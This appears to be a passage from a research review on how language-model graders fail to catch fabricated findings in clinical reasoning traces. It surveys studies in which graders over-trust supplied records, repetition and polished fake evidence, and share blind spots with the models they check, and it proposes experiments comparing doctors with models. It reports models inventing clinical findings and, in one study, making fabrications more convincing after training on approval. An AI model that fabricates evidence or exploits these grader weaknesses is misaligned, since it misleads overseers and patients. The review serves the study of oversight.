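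Some of the verdicts may be defensible. In one case, the evidence generally refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen), with a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A reasonable reader might still call the claim refuted. Xu planned an independent human review of the labels but didn't complete it.

The crackles are more like claims with insufficient evidence, because the doctor's note neither reports crackles nor rules them out. The graders judged between 8.6% and 28.6% of 35 such claims to be supported or refuted by the evidence. They did the same for 38% to 48% of another 50 claims, from a test Xu constructed. Xu doesn't report how many of these verdicts were "supported", the verdict that would let an invented finding through.

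### Trust in records, repetition and polish

Graders sometimes rely on what they are given over their own judgement. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found that a single line could stop graders from catching an error they would otherwise catch. The graders checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They were given the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. In some versions they were also given a line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the entries.

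The table covers 24 outdated citations whose replacement was missing from the record. It shows how many each grader caught.

| Grader | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Same record, labelled as an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

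Only the label changed, so the graders had the same evidence throughout and the comparison isolates the effect of trust. The label made a large difference for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude's results moved in the same direction, but it had lost fewer detections to begin with, so it had less room to improve, and the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

When the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true, the graders still caught no more than 11 of the 24 errors. They seem to have treated the lack of a recorded replacement as evidence that nothing had changed. Shah and colleagues can't say why, but the reply format may be part of the explanation. When they added an option to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other graders rarely or never used it.

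The warning also led to more false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of 48 valid standards as replaced when it had only the texts, none when it also had the record, and 8 again when the warning was added. With the warning, it seems to have disregarded the record instead of weighing it against the texts. Warning a clinical grader might likewise help it catch more invented findings but also raise more false alarms.

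Model graders can be more likely to accept a false claim when they see several copies of the same report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested graders on news reports containing false claims about invented people, so the graders had no relevant knowledge to draw on. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical copies from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% was not significant.

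A note explaining that the copies came from one source made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected all the true ones about invented people. The note seems to have acted as a warning, since without it the model accepted claims from a single source more than half the time.

A trace might mention crackles in the findings, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. It is unclear whether this repetition would persuade a grader. When all three copies of a claim came from the same outlet, phi4 still accepted 62% of the claims, but Llama accepted none. The experiment also didn't test repetition within a single document.

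**Polished evidence can be persuasive too.** In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models how far they believed false news claims, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Adding fabricated supporting evidence raised the scores by an average of 93.0%. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 (disbelief) to 3.91 (belief).

The quality of the writing seems to have mattered. A first draft of the evidence left GPT-5 at 1.72, but revised versions that sounded more credible produced the increase. Similarly, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people found fabricated support more convincing after the model had trained on approval.

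Reasoning didn't protect the graders, and Qwen-turbo's belief scores were 23.1% higher with it on than off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models favour a coherent account over their existing knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reasoning led some graders to rely more on their own knowledge than on the reference. Reasoning may help a model build a case for whichever answer it finds more plausible, which would explain both results, but neither study tested this.

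Human experts also found the fabricated evidence credible, rating it 3.79 out of 5 on average. GPT-5 gave it 4.10 in a separate evaluation, but the instructions differed, so the gap means little. Neither the people nor the models checked the evidence against a source, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted it after seeing the original article.

### Whether the author and the grader share errors

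Using a second model as the grader is less of a safeguard if it shares the author's expectations.

To measure how much two models' errors overlap, researchers first have to allow for agreement by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, their adjusted agreement is

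(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a version of this measure that also uses the probabilities models assign to each answer and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In one study, nine models graded other models' answers without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate.

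*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors with accurate models from other companies. Using one model's answers as the key for marking others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

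Tan and colleagues found that a second model repeated only 9.6% of the first model's consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60% figure because theirs includes questions that the second model answered correctly, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can catch many errors and still share many of the rest.

More recent models show strong overlap as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two graders each miss a share *m* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss the same one is

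P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two graders each missed 8% of errors (*m* = 8%) and their misses were uncorrelated, both would miss 0.64% of errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss 4.8%, more than seven times as many. By Hossain and colleagues' measure, the three graders provided about as much information as 1.4 independent graders.

Among the six strongest models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's three Gemini models (0.40). Choosing a grader from another company may therefore not help much. The strong models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models, but the small models were much less accurate.

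**Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key.** Suppose 3% of a test's labels are wrong and two graders each make genuine errors on 5% of items, independently of each other. Both will usually appear to be wrong on the mislabelled items, so their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33 even though they share no blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among their ten open graders. But wrong labels matter more for accurate graders, because they account for a larger share of those graders' apparent mistakes.

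Shared training is also only one possible cause of genuine overlap in graders' errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated grader. It lists overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions and reluctance to award top marks as other possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

These studies measured wrong answers and preferences, not whether graders catch fabricated evidence when they can read the source. Goel and colleagues' graders had no reference. A grader that shares the expectation of crackles with the model that wrote the reasoning could still catch the fabrication by reading the note. The results on swapped references suggest that some graders would miss it, but they don't show that graders from the same model family as the writer would do worse.

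### How to compare people and models directly

A trial with planted findings, like the one suggested for physicians checking visit notes, could also compare people with models. Doctors and several models would grade the same traces, and the trial would again use typical and unusual findings and vary the author's name. Each trace would also appear with a second version of the note that did report the finding, so that a grader that rejected everything would not get a perfect score.

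The note would stay in view, and doctors would have enough time to read it. For models, the researchers would repeat the test without the note and see how much the verdicts changed. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Typical inventions missed more than unusual ones? | Other sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Near match in meaning | Yes | More misses when the note contains a similar finding |
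| Note neglected | Yes, if the grader relies on medical knowledge | Removing the note changes few verdicts |
| Trust in the author | Not necessarily | Changing the author's name changes verdicts |

Planted findings can't show whether a grader shares the author's blind spots, because the researchers wrote them. That test needs fabrications that models produced themselves. Suppose models from families A and B each write traces and grade both sets, and miss the following shares of fabrications:

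| | Fabrications by A | Fabrications by B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 30% | 20% |
| Grader B | 22% | 24% |

Grader A's miss rate is 8 points higher than grader B's on A's fabrications and 4 points lower on B's, a difference of 12 points. Comparing both graders on both sets keeps this figure from being inflated by one grader being more lenient or one author's fabrications being harder to spot. A value near zero would suggest that model family makes little difference.

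Doctors should grade the same traces. If they miss the same fabrications as both models, the most likely reason is that those details are plausible to anyone who knows medicine. If the doctors catch fabrications that both models miss, the cause is more likely to be something the models have in common, such as their training or the way they use the note.
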